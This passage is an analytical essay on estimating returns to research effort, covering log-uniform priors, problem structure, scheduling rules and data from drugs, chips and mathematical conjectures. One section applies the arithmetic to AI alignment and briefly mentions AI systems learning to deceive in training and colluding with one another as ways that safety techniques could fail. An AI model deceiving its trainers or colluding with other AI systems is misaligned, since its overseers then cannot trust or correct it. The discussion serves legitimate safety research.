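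The formula also fails when nobody is working on a problem, because dividing by an R of zero gives an infinite value. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This floor is sensible, but it determines the estimate for the problems that look most neglected. If the true figure were $10,000, the formula would give a value 100 times higher, but the estimator would still have to find someone who could use the money.

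Cotton-Barratt's example of the COVID-19 vaccine comes from a comment on Kwa's post. Knowledge of how a problem is structured should override the hundredfold range, just as it should override the log-uniform prior. Anyone who says that one cause is 100 times less tractable than another should be able to point to a likely impossibility, a missing method or an obstacle to spending the money.

### Using one best guess for difficulty

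Tractability in the formula is an average over many possible difficulties. Replacing that average with one best guess causes an error that depends on whether extra effort determines if the problem ever gets solved or only when.

*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* warns that for all-or-nothing problems, where only a complete solution has value, a single estimate of difficulty can make extra effort look certain to decide whether the problem is solved. Under a log-uniform prior, the chance that extra effort makes the difference is inversely proportional to the number of orders of magnitude in the range of possible difficulties, as long as the effort falls inside that range.

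Moorhouse recommends a "moderate fatalism" about such problems. A person can accept that their own work will probably not decide the outcome and still think it is worth doing for the small chance that it will.

Cotton-Barratt replied that a single guess can also make work look less valuable than it is, if the guess puts a solution out of reach. Moorhouse agreed.

Cotton-Barratt also argued that extra work often makes a solution come sooner rather than determining whether it comes at all. Moorhouse answered that the model doesn't include time, so "solved" has to mean solved by a deadline or before some other event. Both are right about different problems. A solution needed by a fixed date may be worth nothing a year late, but a vaccine for an ancient disease would still be worth having.

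For problems without a deadline, using a single best guess of the difficulty tends to underestimate the value of extra effort. If total effort doubles every five years in the running example and the problem is certainly solvable, one extra researcher-year brings the solution forward by 55 minutes on average. A planner who assumed the median remaining difficulty, about 316,000 researcher-years, would estimate 12 minutes. One who assumed the mean, about 1.45 million, would estimate less than three. The time saved is inversely proportional to difficulty, so the easy cases raise the true average far more than the hard cases lower it. When effort grows steadily, using the mean difficulty always understates the value of a speed-up.

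### When importance depends on difficulty

Multiplying averages together can give a misleading estimate, even when each average is accurate. Moorhouse imagines somebody who tosses a coin to choose between two puzzles and hides the chosen one in a box. One puzzle pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. The average prize is $500.50 and the average chance of success is about 50%, so multiplying them values an hour's work at about $250. The true value is less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the puzzle that almost certainly won't be solved in an hour.

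The same thing can happen in an ITN estimate when a problem is important mainly in the cases where it is hard. The estimator should then work out the value separately for each case and average at the end. For all-or-nothing problems, Moorhouse suggests directly estimating the value of a solution and the chance that the extra work determines whether the problem is solved. Under the ITN framework, an extra bit of progress on such a problem usually has no value and occasionally has the full value of a solution, which is very different from what people ordinarily mean by importance or tractability.

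### Outcomes that may already be settled

Sometimes the uncertain quantity is the chance that things will turn out well without extra help. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), which Moorhouse wrote from an idea of Cotton-Barratt's and a formal model by Carlo Leonardo Attubato, gives the example of a campaigner who thinks a city council bill has a 50% chance of passing. The councillors might be undecided, in which case lobbying could help. Or the mayor might already have decided for or against the bill, with most of the council ready to follow, and the campaigner doesn't know which. Lobbying is worth much less in the second case, even though the odds are the same.

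The hidden-difficulty model assumes that each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor, whatever the odds were to begin with. Effort that raises the odds by 10% lifts a 50% chance of success to about 52.4%, but a 1% chance only to about 1.1%.

In general, if the chance is c, a small unit of effort raises it by α × c × (1 − c). Here α measures how strongly effort affects the logarithm of the odds. If the estimator is unsure of c, the expected gain is the average of this expression. Let m be the mean of c. The average of c² equals m² plus the variance, which measures how widely the possible values of c are spread, so:

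**expected influence = α × (m(1 − m) − variance)**

For a given mean, more uncertainty about c always lowers the expected influence. If the campaigner knows that the bill's chance is exactly 50%, the part in brackets is 0.25. If the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the part in brackets is 0.09, a fall of 64%. If the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, it is about 0.01, and lobbying has about a twenty-fifth of the influence it has when the chance is known to be 50%. If the chance must be either 0% or 100%, lobbying has no influence.

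Forethought applied the model to whether humanity will flourish, that is, reach a mostly great future if it survives. As a best guess, Moorhouse puts most of the probability on the chance of flourishing being close to zero, about 10% on it being between 10% and 95%, and a little on flourishing being nearly certain. This spread makes the expected influence of work on flourishing about 60% lower than it would be if the chance were known exactly.

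Uncertainty also reduces the value of work on survival, but Moorhouse guesses that the reduction is smaller. People have more evidence about survival, including nuclear near misses, which suggest that survival isn't guaranteed. After both adjustments, work on survival looks about twice as promising relative to work on flourishing as it did before.

These percentages don't measure the absolute value of either kind of work, which depends on α. The value of α can vary enormously between problems, and within a problem as people put in more effort. The formula also requires α to be independent of c. If effort shifts the odds more when success is unlikely, subtracting the variance gives the wrong answer. Comparing flourishing with survival means assuming that a unit of effort shifts the odds of both by similar amounts, and there is little evidence for this.

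Moorhouse is cautious about drawing large conclusions from such abstract categories. He was struck by how small the reductions were, even for outcomes that looked almost completely settled. A commenter on *Is flourishing predetermined?*, the EA Forum summary, objected that the possible futures are lumpier than the model allows and span many more orders of magnitude, from ten billion people staying on Earth for a billion years to the settlement of many galaxies. With so many possible levels of success, a single probability of flourishing leaves out much of what an intervention might change.

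An estimator shouldn't apply the 60% reduction, or one like it, to a chance of success that already comes from a log-uniform prior, because the hidden-difficulty and log-uniform models make incompatible assumptions about what effort does. In Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform model, a given total effort is either enough or not enough, so the outcome is always settled and the hidden-difficulty formula would give extra effort no influence. Yet doubling the effort in the running example has a 10% chance of success if the problem is certainly solvable, because the difficulty may lie just beyond the effort so far. The log-uniform model suits a problem with a threshold that effort can cross, such as a proof, while the hidden-difficulty model suits an outcome that many small influences can make more or less likely, such as a vote.

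## Problems with several parts and fields with many problems

The log-uniform model describes one problem with one threshold. A research field contains many problems, each with its own threshold, and solving a large problem may require solving each of several parts. Combining thresholds can greatly change the returns.

Returns *ex ante* are the returns someone should expect before knowing how difficult the work is, and returns *ex post* are the ones they see afterwards. For a single problem, the chance of success rises smoothly ex ante, but the whole solution arrives in a single step ex post, so the history of a single proof doesn't show logarithmic returns.

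A field with many problems can also show logarithmic returns ex post, because many small steps add up to a roughly smooth curve. Suppose a field has 100 problems, and the difficulty of each is an independent draw from the running example's prior. About 25 should need between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years, and the actual number will usually be between 17 and 33. In a field with only four problems, there is a 32% chance that none falls in that range.

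These two claims depend on different things. An estimator who is very unsure how hard a problem is can expect logarithmic returns from it, but a field has logarithmic returns ex post only if its problems actually differ in difficulty by orders of magnitude, whatever anyone believes about them.

### The law of logarithmic returns

Cotton-Barratt calls the claim about fields the "law of logarithmic returns". It covers areas with many dissimilar, one-off problems, such as a research field, a campaign for several related policy changes, or a series of innovations in one industry. His argument needs three assumptions:

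- The problems' difficulties are spread fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude.
- Harder problems are not, on average, much more or less valuable than easier ones.
- No single problem is worth far more than the next most valuable.

Suppose a field has 40 problems, ten in each tenfold band of difficulty between 1,000 and 10 million researcher-years. The average difficulty in a band is about 3.9 times the band's lower end, so the ten easiest problems take about 39,000 researcher-years in total, and each later group of ten takes ten times as much work as the one before. Researchers who start with the easiest will have solved 10 problems after 39,000 researcher-years, 20 after 430,000, 30 after 4.3 million and all 40 after 43 million. Each group of ten has about the same total value, so each tenfold increase in effort adds roughly the same benefit. In *Part 4*, Cotton-Barratt (2015)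 looks for this pattern in real data, including drug approvals.

If value rose in proportion to difficulty, every researcher-year would bring the same benefit, so returns would be linear. If the easiest breakthroughs were the most valuable, as Cotton-Barratt thinks they sometimes are, returns would diminish faster than logarithmically.

The law also fails if one discovery is worth as much as the rest of the field combined, because half the value then arrives in a single jump. Cotton-Barratt suggests using either the single-problem model or a hybrid for such a field. A hybrid could treat the big discovery as one problem of unknown difficulty and assume logarithmic returns for everything else.

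Problems in a field may also be related. If a common obstacle makes every problem five times harder than people expected, the curve shifts along the logarithmic scale but keeps its shape, so the logarithmic law still holds. The law fits less well if a single insight solves many problems at once. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose the 68 open problems in *FrontierMath Erdős*, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, so that solving one would not immediately solve another. But seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, sets of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. They acknowledge that one new insight might solve all seven, although they would find that very surprising.

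### Choosing which problem to work on

The returns also depend on the order in which people work on the problems. Cotton-Barratt compares three rules:

- **Best ratio first.** Start with the problem that has the highest ratio of benefit to difficulty. People who knew everything about the problems would do this.
- **Easiest first.** Ignore the benefits and start with the least difficult problem. This suits people who know the difficulties but not the benefits.
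- **All in parallel.** Give every unsolved problem the same effort. This suits people who know nothing about the problems.

The example with 40 problems used the easiest-first rule. Choosing the problem with the best ratio of benefit to difficulty first gives a similar result. If difficulties vary over several orders of magnitude and benefits vary less, so do the ratios, and the same argument applies, though perhaps over a different range of effort. Real researchers have only partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between those of the best-ratio and parallel rules.

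Cotton-Barratt tried the parallel rule in a spreadsheet with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest has a difficulty of 1 and each of the others is 5% harder than the one before, so the hardest has a difficulty of 125. He gives their total difficulty as 2,484, but that is the sum for only 99 problems, and the sum for all 100 is 2,610. His other figures for this case are correct.

| Total effort | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
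|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |
| 2,610 | 100 | 100 |

Because the problems are equally valuable, taking the best ratio first is the same as taking the easiest first. Each doubling of effort in the table then solves 13 or 14 more problems, so returns are very close to logarithmic. Under the parallel rule, no problem is solved until total effort reaches 100, because every problem must receive one unit before the easiest is solved. Each doubling after that solves more problems than the last (15, 17, 18 and then 22), because fewer unsolved problems are left to share the effort.

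If returns were exactly logarithmic, the return to an extra unit of effort would fall by a factor of 2 as total effort rose from 1,000 to 2,000. Under the parallel rule, it falls by a factor of about 1.4. In a larger field of 200 problems, where the hardest is about 16,000 times as hard as the easiest, it falls by a factor of 1.9, which is close to logarithmic.

Cotton-Barratt doubts that the remaining distortion matters much in practice. It arises because the list of problems is fixed, whereas a growing field usually finds new questions faster than it answers old ones. He suggests the classification of finite simple groups as one possible exception, where mathematicians set out to complete a definite list.

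AI benchmarks made of open problems use the parallel rule almost exactly. Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems and the others solved none. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, and the share they solved rose roughly with the logarithm of spending. A field with only 3% of its problems solved is near its beginning, when Cotton-Barratt expects the logarithmic approximation to be poor.

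### The best order when difficulty is unknown

The parallel rule can be the best plan. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains a method for deciding which of several jobs to work on next. Each job gets a score, called its Gittins index, that depends only on that job, and the worker always picks the job with the best score. If the jobs are independent and the worker can switch at any time, this gives the lowest possible average completion time and the shortest expected wait for the first success.

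When the worker knows how long each job will take, it is optimal to follow the easiest-first rule and always work on the job with the least work remaining. When the lengths are unknown, the worker scores each job by considering various cutoffs at which to stop. For each cutoff, they divide the expected work up to that point by the chance of finishing before it. The job's score is the lowest of these ratios.

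Suppose there are several equally valuable problems that all follow the running example's prior. The Gittins rule then has three stages:

1. Work on each problem in turn until it has had about 3,000 researcher-years. There is no point in spreading effort more thinly, because less than 1,000 has no chance of success.
2. Work on all the unsolved problems in parallel until each has had about 1.7 million researcher-years.
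3. Finish the remaining problems one at a time.

The parallel rule is therefore right for most of the range. The switch at 1.7 million happens because the upper bound is getting close, so the switch is only as trustworthy as that bound.

Cotton-Barratt also considers people who know the benefit of each problem but not its difficulty. He conjectures that they should work on all the problems in parallel, with effort proportional to benefit. The Gittins index supports this if each problem's score is multiplied by its benefit. Under a Pareto prior, the chance of success from one more unit of effort is inversely proportional to the effort so far, so his rule makes the next unit equally valuable on every problem. Under the running example's prior, the rule is slightly off. If one problem has had 10,000 researcher-years, another worth twice as much should have had about 22,700, rather than the 20,000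 his rule gives.

### Problems that need every part, or any one part

A field gets some benefit from each problem researchers solve. But suppose a problem has three parts and is worth nothing until researchers have solved all of them. The difficulty of each part follows the running example's prior, the parts are independent, and each gets the same effort. If s is the chance of solving one part, the chance of solving all three is s³.

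Suppose instead that the three are alternative approaches, any one of which would be enough. The chance that all three fail is (1 − s)³, so the chance of success is 1 − (1 − s)³.

| Effort on each part (researcher-years) | One part alone | All three needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 25% | 1.6% | 58% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 75% | 42% | 98% |
| 10,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

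Neither combination has logarithmic returns, even though every part does. When the problem needs all three parts, successive tenfold increases in effort add about 2, 11, 30 and 58 percentage points to the chance of solving it. When any one part is enough, they add the same amounts in reverse order. A funder who uses the single-problem model will therefore overestimate the value of early work when all three parts are needed and underestimate it when one is enough.

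The table gives each part the stated effort, so the total is up to three times as large. If researchers can move to another part as soon as they solve one, they need much less total effort. A total of 100,000 researcher-years then has about a 10% chance of solving all three parts, not far below the 12.5% chance when each part gets 100,000. The hardest part usually takes most of the effort, as Cotton-Barratt warns when discussing problems with sub-questions.

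If any one of several approaches would solve a problem, spreading the effort among them usually raises the chance of success. For example, 100,000 researcher-years would have a 50% chance of success if spent on a single approach and a 76% chance if divided equally among three. If the problem needs every part, the order of work doesn't affect when the last part is finished, because researchers must do all the work anyway. The order does matter if a part may be impossible, and it then makes sense to start with the part where the least work could show that the whole project is hopeless.

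The chance that a problem is impossible also grows with the number of parts if all of them must be solved, and shrinks if solving any one is enough. If each of three parts independently has a 20% chance of being impossible, there is a 51% chance that all three are possible and a 99% chance that at least one is.

Partial success is much more informative here than in the single-problem model. Suppose each of three parts has had 10,000 researcher-years and is about to get another 10,000. If the problem needs all three parts, the chance of finishing is 0.1% if researchers have solved none, 1% if they have solved one, and 10% if they have solved two. Somebody who knew only the total effort could therefore misjudge the chance by a factor of 100. If the three are instead alternative approaches that have all failed so far, the same new effort has a 27% chance of success.

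### Correlated parts

These figures assume that learning how hard one part is says nothing about the others. Often it does, because the parts depend on the same missing idea or the same assumption. At the extreme, all three parts have the same difficulty. They then behave like a single problem, with logarithmic returns, whether the solution needs all of them or only one. The table shows the chance of success when each part gets 100,000 researcher-years:

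| Relationship between the parts' difficulties | All three needed | Any one enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| Even chance of being identical or independent | 31% | 69% |
| Identical | 50% | 50% |

Correlation helps when the problem needs every part, because if one part is easy, the others probably are too, but it hurts when any one approach would be enough, because the approaches tend to fail together. In the middle row, if 100,000 researcher-years on one approach fail, the chance that the same effort would succeed on another falls from 50% to 25%. Wu finds a similar effect when approaches share an unknown difficulty, and notes that standard index rules such as Gittins's no longer apply.

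A small chance that failures are correlated can account for almost all of the risk that every safeguard fails. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai give an example with ten safety techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 10%. Even a 1% chance of perfect correlation raises the risk to about one in a thousand, and adding more techniques of the same kind would then barely reduce it.

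Approaches can also be negatively correlated. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7, so Adamczewski and Bloom turned the problem into three conjectures, of which at most one can be true. If three approaches each have a 25% chance of success and no two can both succeed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, compared with 58% if they were independent.

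### What each structure would mean for alignment

Some proposals for aligning AI need several things to go right. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show to argue that a slightly superhuman AI research assistant is safe. The developer trains the system by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge, which is meant to reward honesty. The argument has four main claims:

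1. Training has brought both debaters close to their best strategies.
2. Debaters using those strategies make mistakes in only a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays low after the system is deployed.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The developer needs to establish all four claims. If each were an independent research problem with the running example's prior, 100,000 researcher-years on each would give about a 6% chance of establishing them all, and a million on each would give a 32% chance. The real claims are unlikely to be equally hard. A developer can make the fourth easier by limiting what the system is allowed to do. The first depends partly on guaranteeing that the AIs aren't avoiding strategies that training would reward, which Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do.

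If alignment as a whole is like this, a long period of funding with few results would be normal, even in a programme that later succeeds. Work on one part would be worth little if nobody was working on another, so a funder should look for the part that is furthest behind.

Dung and Mai describe a different structure, in which developers combine several techniques, each meant to keep a system safe on its own. In that case, early research is the most valuable, and a second or third technique adds a lot as long as it fails under different conditions from the others. Dung and Mai check seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as AI systems learning to deceive early in training.

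By their assessment, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Two related techniques are vulnerable to the same five and also to collusion between AIs. One replaces the human raters with an AI, and the other uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. A funder who counted these three as independent approaches would be far too optimistic. Debate complements representation engineering, which finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Only one of the seven conditions clearly affects both.

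Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It concerns whether a finished technique would work, not how much research it would take to develop. The same arithmetic applies to both questions, but an estimate of whether an approach will help needs to include both the chance that it is developed and the chance that it works once developed. If each is 50%, the approach has a 25% chance of helping.

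A problem can also combine the two structures. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent arguments might together make a decent case for safety even if each has flaws. Suppose a problem has three independent approaches, each needing three independent parts. With 10,000 researcher-years on every part, the chance that at least one approach succeeds is 5%. With 100,000 it is 33%, and with a million it is 81%. Returns per order of magnitude are low at first, highest between 100,000 and a million, and lower again after that.

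Alignment might instead be more like a field, where hundreds of separate improvements each make AI systems somewhat safer. Past progress would then be a reasonable guide to future progress, and a funder could expect each doubling of effort to yield about as much improvement as the last. A funder couldn't safely infer this if most of the value depended on a final missing part.

Some research would be useful under any of these structures. Six of Dung and Mai's seven techniques could fail if a system behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. Research that prevented this would supply a missing part if alignment needs every part, and remove a shared cause of failure if any one technique is enough.

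## Checking logarithmic returns against data

We can't test a log-uniform prior on a single problem. If the problem in the running example turned out to need 300,000 researcher-years, that would fit the log-uniform, log-normal and Pareto priors alike. A test needs many problems, or a field whose total effort has grown enormously. In most measured fields, extra effort achieves less as the field grows. But it's rarely clear whether returns are logarithmic or follow some power of effort, and the answer often depends on how researchers measure output.

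### What would count as a test

The most direct test is to compare forecasts with results. Suppose people used the model to give each of 100 independent problems a 10% chance of being solved in the next doubling of effort. If the forecasts were sound, researchers would usually solve between 4 and 16 of the problems. Thirty solutions would show the forecasts were too pessimistic, but 13 would be little evidence either way. This test is slow, because a field's total effort can take years to double, so most people look at past research instead.

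Past research can show how output rose with effort, but only if effort grew a lot. If total effort grows from 10 units to 100 and then to 1,000, the second step adds as much output as the first under logarithmic returns, but 3.2 times as much if output rises as the square root of effort. Even rough data could be enough to distinguish the two. If effort only doubles twice, the second doubling adds 1.4 times as much as the first under the square-root rule, and noise could easily hide the difference from logarithmic returns.

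Another problem, which more data of the same kind can't fix, is that research effort has often grown by a fairly steady percentage each year. The logarithm of total effort has therefore risen in a nearly straight line over time. Anything that improves steadily with time will look like logarithmic returns to effort, even if the effort didn't cause the improvement.

### Rescher's law

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed a law of logarithmic returns in *Scientific Progress* (1978), 37 years before Cotton-Barratt's posts. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher combines exponential growth in the scale of science with linear growth in knowledge. If science doubles in size at regular intervals and each interval brings the same number of important findings, then each doubling brings the same number of important findings.

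The law depends on counting only the best work. In Rescher's formula, the number of first-rate results is proportional to the logarithm of total output. If a field grows from 1,000 papers to a million, its number of first-rate results only doubles.

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested logarithmic returns against publication data from nineteenth-century mathematics and physics. The data supported Rescher's principle except in the early phases of each discipline, where a square-root law seemed to fit better. This agrees with Cotton-Barratt's warning that the logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning of a field. Output grew more slowly at higher quality levels, as Rescher had predicted. But the relationship between the logarithm of manpower and the number of first-rate contributors fluctuated strongly instead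 of following a straight line, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that science advances in cycles.

Counting new formulas, theorems and axioms in the same century of mathematics gave constant or increasing returns, so the data support logarithmic returns only for first-rate work. It's also hard to decide what is first-rate without that choice determining the result. If historians give each generation about the same amount of space, the total number of important findings will appear to grow linearly, however much each generation really found.

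### Drugs, manufacturing and medical research

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, looks for logarithmic returns in drug approvals, experience curves, quality of life and the history of research. *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, a guide to the series, says that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation, and cites both the data and the theory about fields as support.

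Drug approvals show the steepest decline. Jack Scannell, who studies productivity in drug research, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* gives the same finding, from a 2012 paper by Scannell and colleagues, as a halving roughly every nine years.

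Under logarithmic returns, the number of drugs produced by an extra dollar is inversely proportional to cumulative spending. The decline therefore fits the law if cumulative spending doubled about every nine years, in which case each nine-year period should have produced the same number of drugs. If cumulative spending grew more slowly, returns diminished faster than logarithmically. Factors unrelated to how hard the remaining drugs were to find, such as stricter regulation or worse management, could also have contributed to the decline.

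The trend broke around 2010, and approvals per dollar rose modestly. Logarithmic returns don't predict a rise while spending continues. But Scannell adds that the number of eligible patients per new drug fell at the same time, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Counting approvals gives a drug for a few thousand people the same weight as one for millions, so benefit per dollar may not have risen.

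An *experience curve* describes how the cost of making something falls as manufacturers make more of it. In the usual form, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by the same percentage. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors* reports that a comparison of several such cost laws across 62 technologies found progress to be predictable in many industries.

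Experience curves are weak evidence for the logarithmic law, because whether they fit depends on the units. If each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, the cost of a $100 product falls to $80, then $64, then $51.20. The percentage cut is constant, so returns are logarithmic when measured in percentages. But the savings in dollars are $20, $16 and $12.80, which diminish faster than logarithmically. Experience curves also plot costs against total production rather than research effort, and a factory can learn a lot from repeating a task it already knows how to do.

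Max Dalton described an early estimate by Cotton-Barratt for medical research as a whole, which assumes logarithmic returns instead of testing them. Cotton-Barratt put the resources going into medical research at the equivalent of $600 billion a year, growing by 3% annually, and guessed that a year of this research adds about 2 million years of healthy life for the people who die in any one year. Under logarithmic returns, the benefit of bringing later discoveries forward shrinks at the same rate that spending grows, so the total benefit is about 33 times the first year's. The resulting cost is about $8,500 per year of healthy life, with a rough 90% range of $2,000 to $36,000.

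If output rose with the square root of total effort rather than its logarithm, the benefit would fade at 1.5% a year instead of 3%, and the estimated cost per year of healthy life would halve. That change is much smaller than the estimate's existing range.

*Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* notes that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it assumed that returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities. Under that assumption, doubling the spending lowers the value of the next dollar by 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns. Both are modelling choices, so they aren't separate evidence about the true shape of returns.

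### Whether ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known measurements of research productivity come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find*, a set of slides about their paper, describes how they divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. They then divide the growth rate of some output, such as crop yields or the density of transistors on a chip, by that number. The result is *research productivity*, the percentage growth per effective researcher.

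Alfonseca (2019) quotes the main finding of Bloom and his colleagues, that research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. For computer chips, they found that doubling transistor density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

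It's tempting to treat this as confirmation of logarithmic returns, but steady exponential growth from exponentially growing effort is a power law. Transistor density doubles about every two years in Moore's law, while a decline of 6.8% a year at constant growth means that the number of researchers doubled about every ten. So each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density. The table describes the same history in three ways:

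| Output | What happened with each doubling of research effort | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | It rose more than thirtyfold | A steep power law |
| The logarithm of density | It rose by the same amount | Logarithmic returns |
| Percentage growth per researcher | It halved | Falling productivity |

Suppose that income per person across the whole economy grows by 2% a year. In the 13 years that research effort takes to double, income rises by about 29%. Each doubling of effort therefore adds about 29% more dollars of income per person than the one before. Returns are logarithmic only if output is measured as the logarithm of income.

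The right measure depends on what a solved problem is worth. A new material that shrinks every transistor by 5% gives the same percentage gain whether a chip holds a thousand transistors or a billion. If discoveries work like this, it makes sense to measure output in percentages, and Bloom's results fit Cotton-Barratt's law fairly well. But if a discovery brings a fixed benefit, such as 1,000 lives saved a year, output should be measured in absolute terms, and it would be wrong to apply the logarithmic pattern from Bloom's data.

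Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate such returns. They start with a standard equation from the economist Chad Jones, where A is the level of output, I is the current research effort, and θ, λ and β are constants:

**growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β**

A higher λ means adding researchers who work in parallel helps more, and a higher β means progress gets harder faster as A rises. For A to grow at a constant rate, I^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate. Each doubling of effort then multiplies A by 2 to the power λ/β, which is a power law again. To describe logarithmic returns with this equation, we have to transform the output first. Erdil and colleagues suggest choosing whichever of a series, its logarithm or its exponential should eventually grow exponentially when effort does. This is sensible for fitting the equation, but a good fit alone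 then isn't enough to tell which shape is right.

The result also depends on how research input is measured. For computer chess, the input could be only the people working on the leading programs, or all researchers working on game-playing programs. Suppose that output grows by 30% a year, the narrow count by 30% and the broad count by 10%. The ratio of output growth to input growth is then 1 with the narrow count and 3 with the broad one. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow counts often grow much faster in a new field because they start so low.

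Often the data aren't enough to show that effort matters. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of research input significantly improves the equation's fit compared with setting λ to zero, which assumes that progress doesn't depend on current effort. This doesn't mean research is useless, because effort has usually risen so smoothly over time that its effect can't be separated from the effect of time.

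Bloom and his colleagues could also study only fields where they could match a clear measure of progress to the research behind it. They left out the falling price of light because many kinds of research contributed to it, including work on electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. The fields they studied may have smoother returns than fields that depend on ideas from elsewhere. Even in computer chess, the efficiency of the leading open-source program, Stockfish, jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks.

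Another set of studies compares research groups of different sizes at the same time. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* (2016) reviews eight of them. Both country-level studies mostly found increasing returns, meaning that a country with twice the inputs got more than twice the papers, patents or other outputs. The university-level studies found increasing, constant and decreasing returns in different places. These results are compatible with the logarithmic law, because a large laboratory could be more efficient than a small one even if each new discovery takes both of them more work than the last.

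### How long mathematical conjectures stay open

Kwa infers from data on mathematical conjectures that returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic. Mathematicians seem to settle a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, while the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially.

*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, 60 settled and 84 open. It estimated that an open conjecture has about a 1% chance of being settled each year, which gives an average wait of 100 years. *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, by Asya Bergal, used a similar list, first compiled in 2014 and updated in 2020, and found that half of the conjectures are settled within 117 years, which corresponds to about a 0.6% chance each year.

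Both analyses include open conjectures, which is essential. Suppose many problems follow the running example's prior and each has had 100,000 researcher-years of work. Researchers will have solved about half of them, and the average difficulty of that half is about 21,500 researcher-years. The average for all the problems is 1.09 million, so someone who studied only the solved ones would underestimate the average difficulty by a factor of 50.

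Arbesman and Courtland ran this risk when they used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41%, which is what a rate of 1% a year gives for the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. But the problem was still open in 2012, and the same rate gives only about 11% for the remaining 12 years. The lack of a proof by the end of 2024 is weak evidence about any of these forecasts because they cover only one problem.

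Even if the constant rate is right, it doesn't quite give the result Kwa wants. If effort grows exponentially and a constant share of the remaining problems is solved each year, then each doubling of effort solves the same share of the *remaining* problems, which is the Pareto pattern. Under a log-uniform prior, each doubling solves the same share of the *original* problems until none is left. The two patterns are similar at first but differ a lot later.

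The table shows the share of open conjectures that mathematicians would settle while total effort doubles. Hisano and Sornette used the world's population, which they found grew at close to 2% a year, as a stand-in for the number of mathematicians. They thought this probably gave too low a number, so the last column uses a faster growth rate.

| Conjectures settled each year | Effort grows by 2% a year | Effort grows by 5% a year |
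|---|---|---|
| 1% (Hisano and Sornette) | 29% | 13% |
| 0.6% (Bergal) | 19% | 8% |

These figures are close to the 10% per doubling that Kwa uses as a baseline. But they depend on the assumption that effort on each conjecture grows as fast as mathematics does, which may be false. Hisano and Sornette found that the number of new conjectures also grew by about 2% a year. If mathematicians divide their time among more conjectures, the effort on each one may stay constant. A constant annual chance would then mean that every researcher-year on a conjecture has the same chance of settling it. Doubling a small total effort would nearly double the chance of success, which is much closer to linear returns.

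The data can't settle whether returns are logarithmic, because nobody records how many hours mathematicians spend on each conjecture. They also can't show whether the waiting times have a heavy tail. At 2% annual growth, the rate at which people posed conjectures 200 years ago was less than a fiftieth of today's, so a list can contain very few 200-year waits. Hisano and Sornette prove that growth in the number of conjectures makes the observed waits tail off at least as fast as an exponential curve, whatever the underlying distribution. They also tried three alternatives to a constant rate, including a log-normal distribution, and couldn't distinguish their fits.

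Lists of famous problems also leave out easy ones. A conjecture proved within a few years rarely becomes well known enough for an encyclopedia. Hisano and Sornette found signs that many such conjectures were missing, so they dropped every wait shorter than 20 years before fitting their models. Bergal adds that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make old conjectures look easier than they were. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

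### AI systems as solvers

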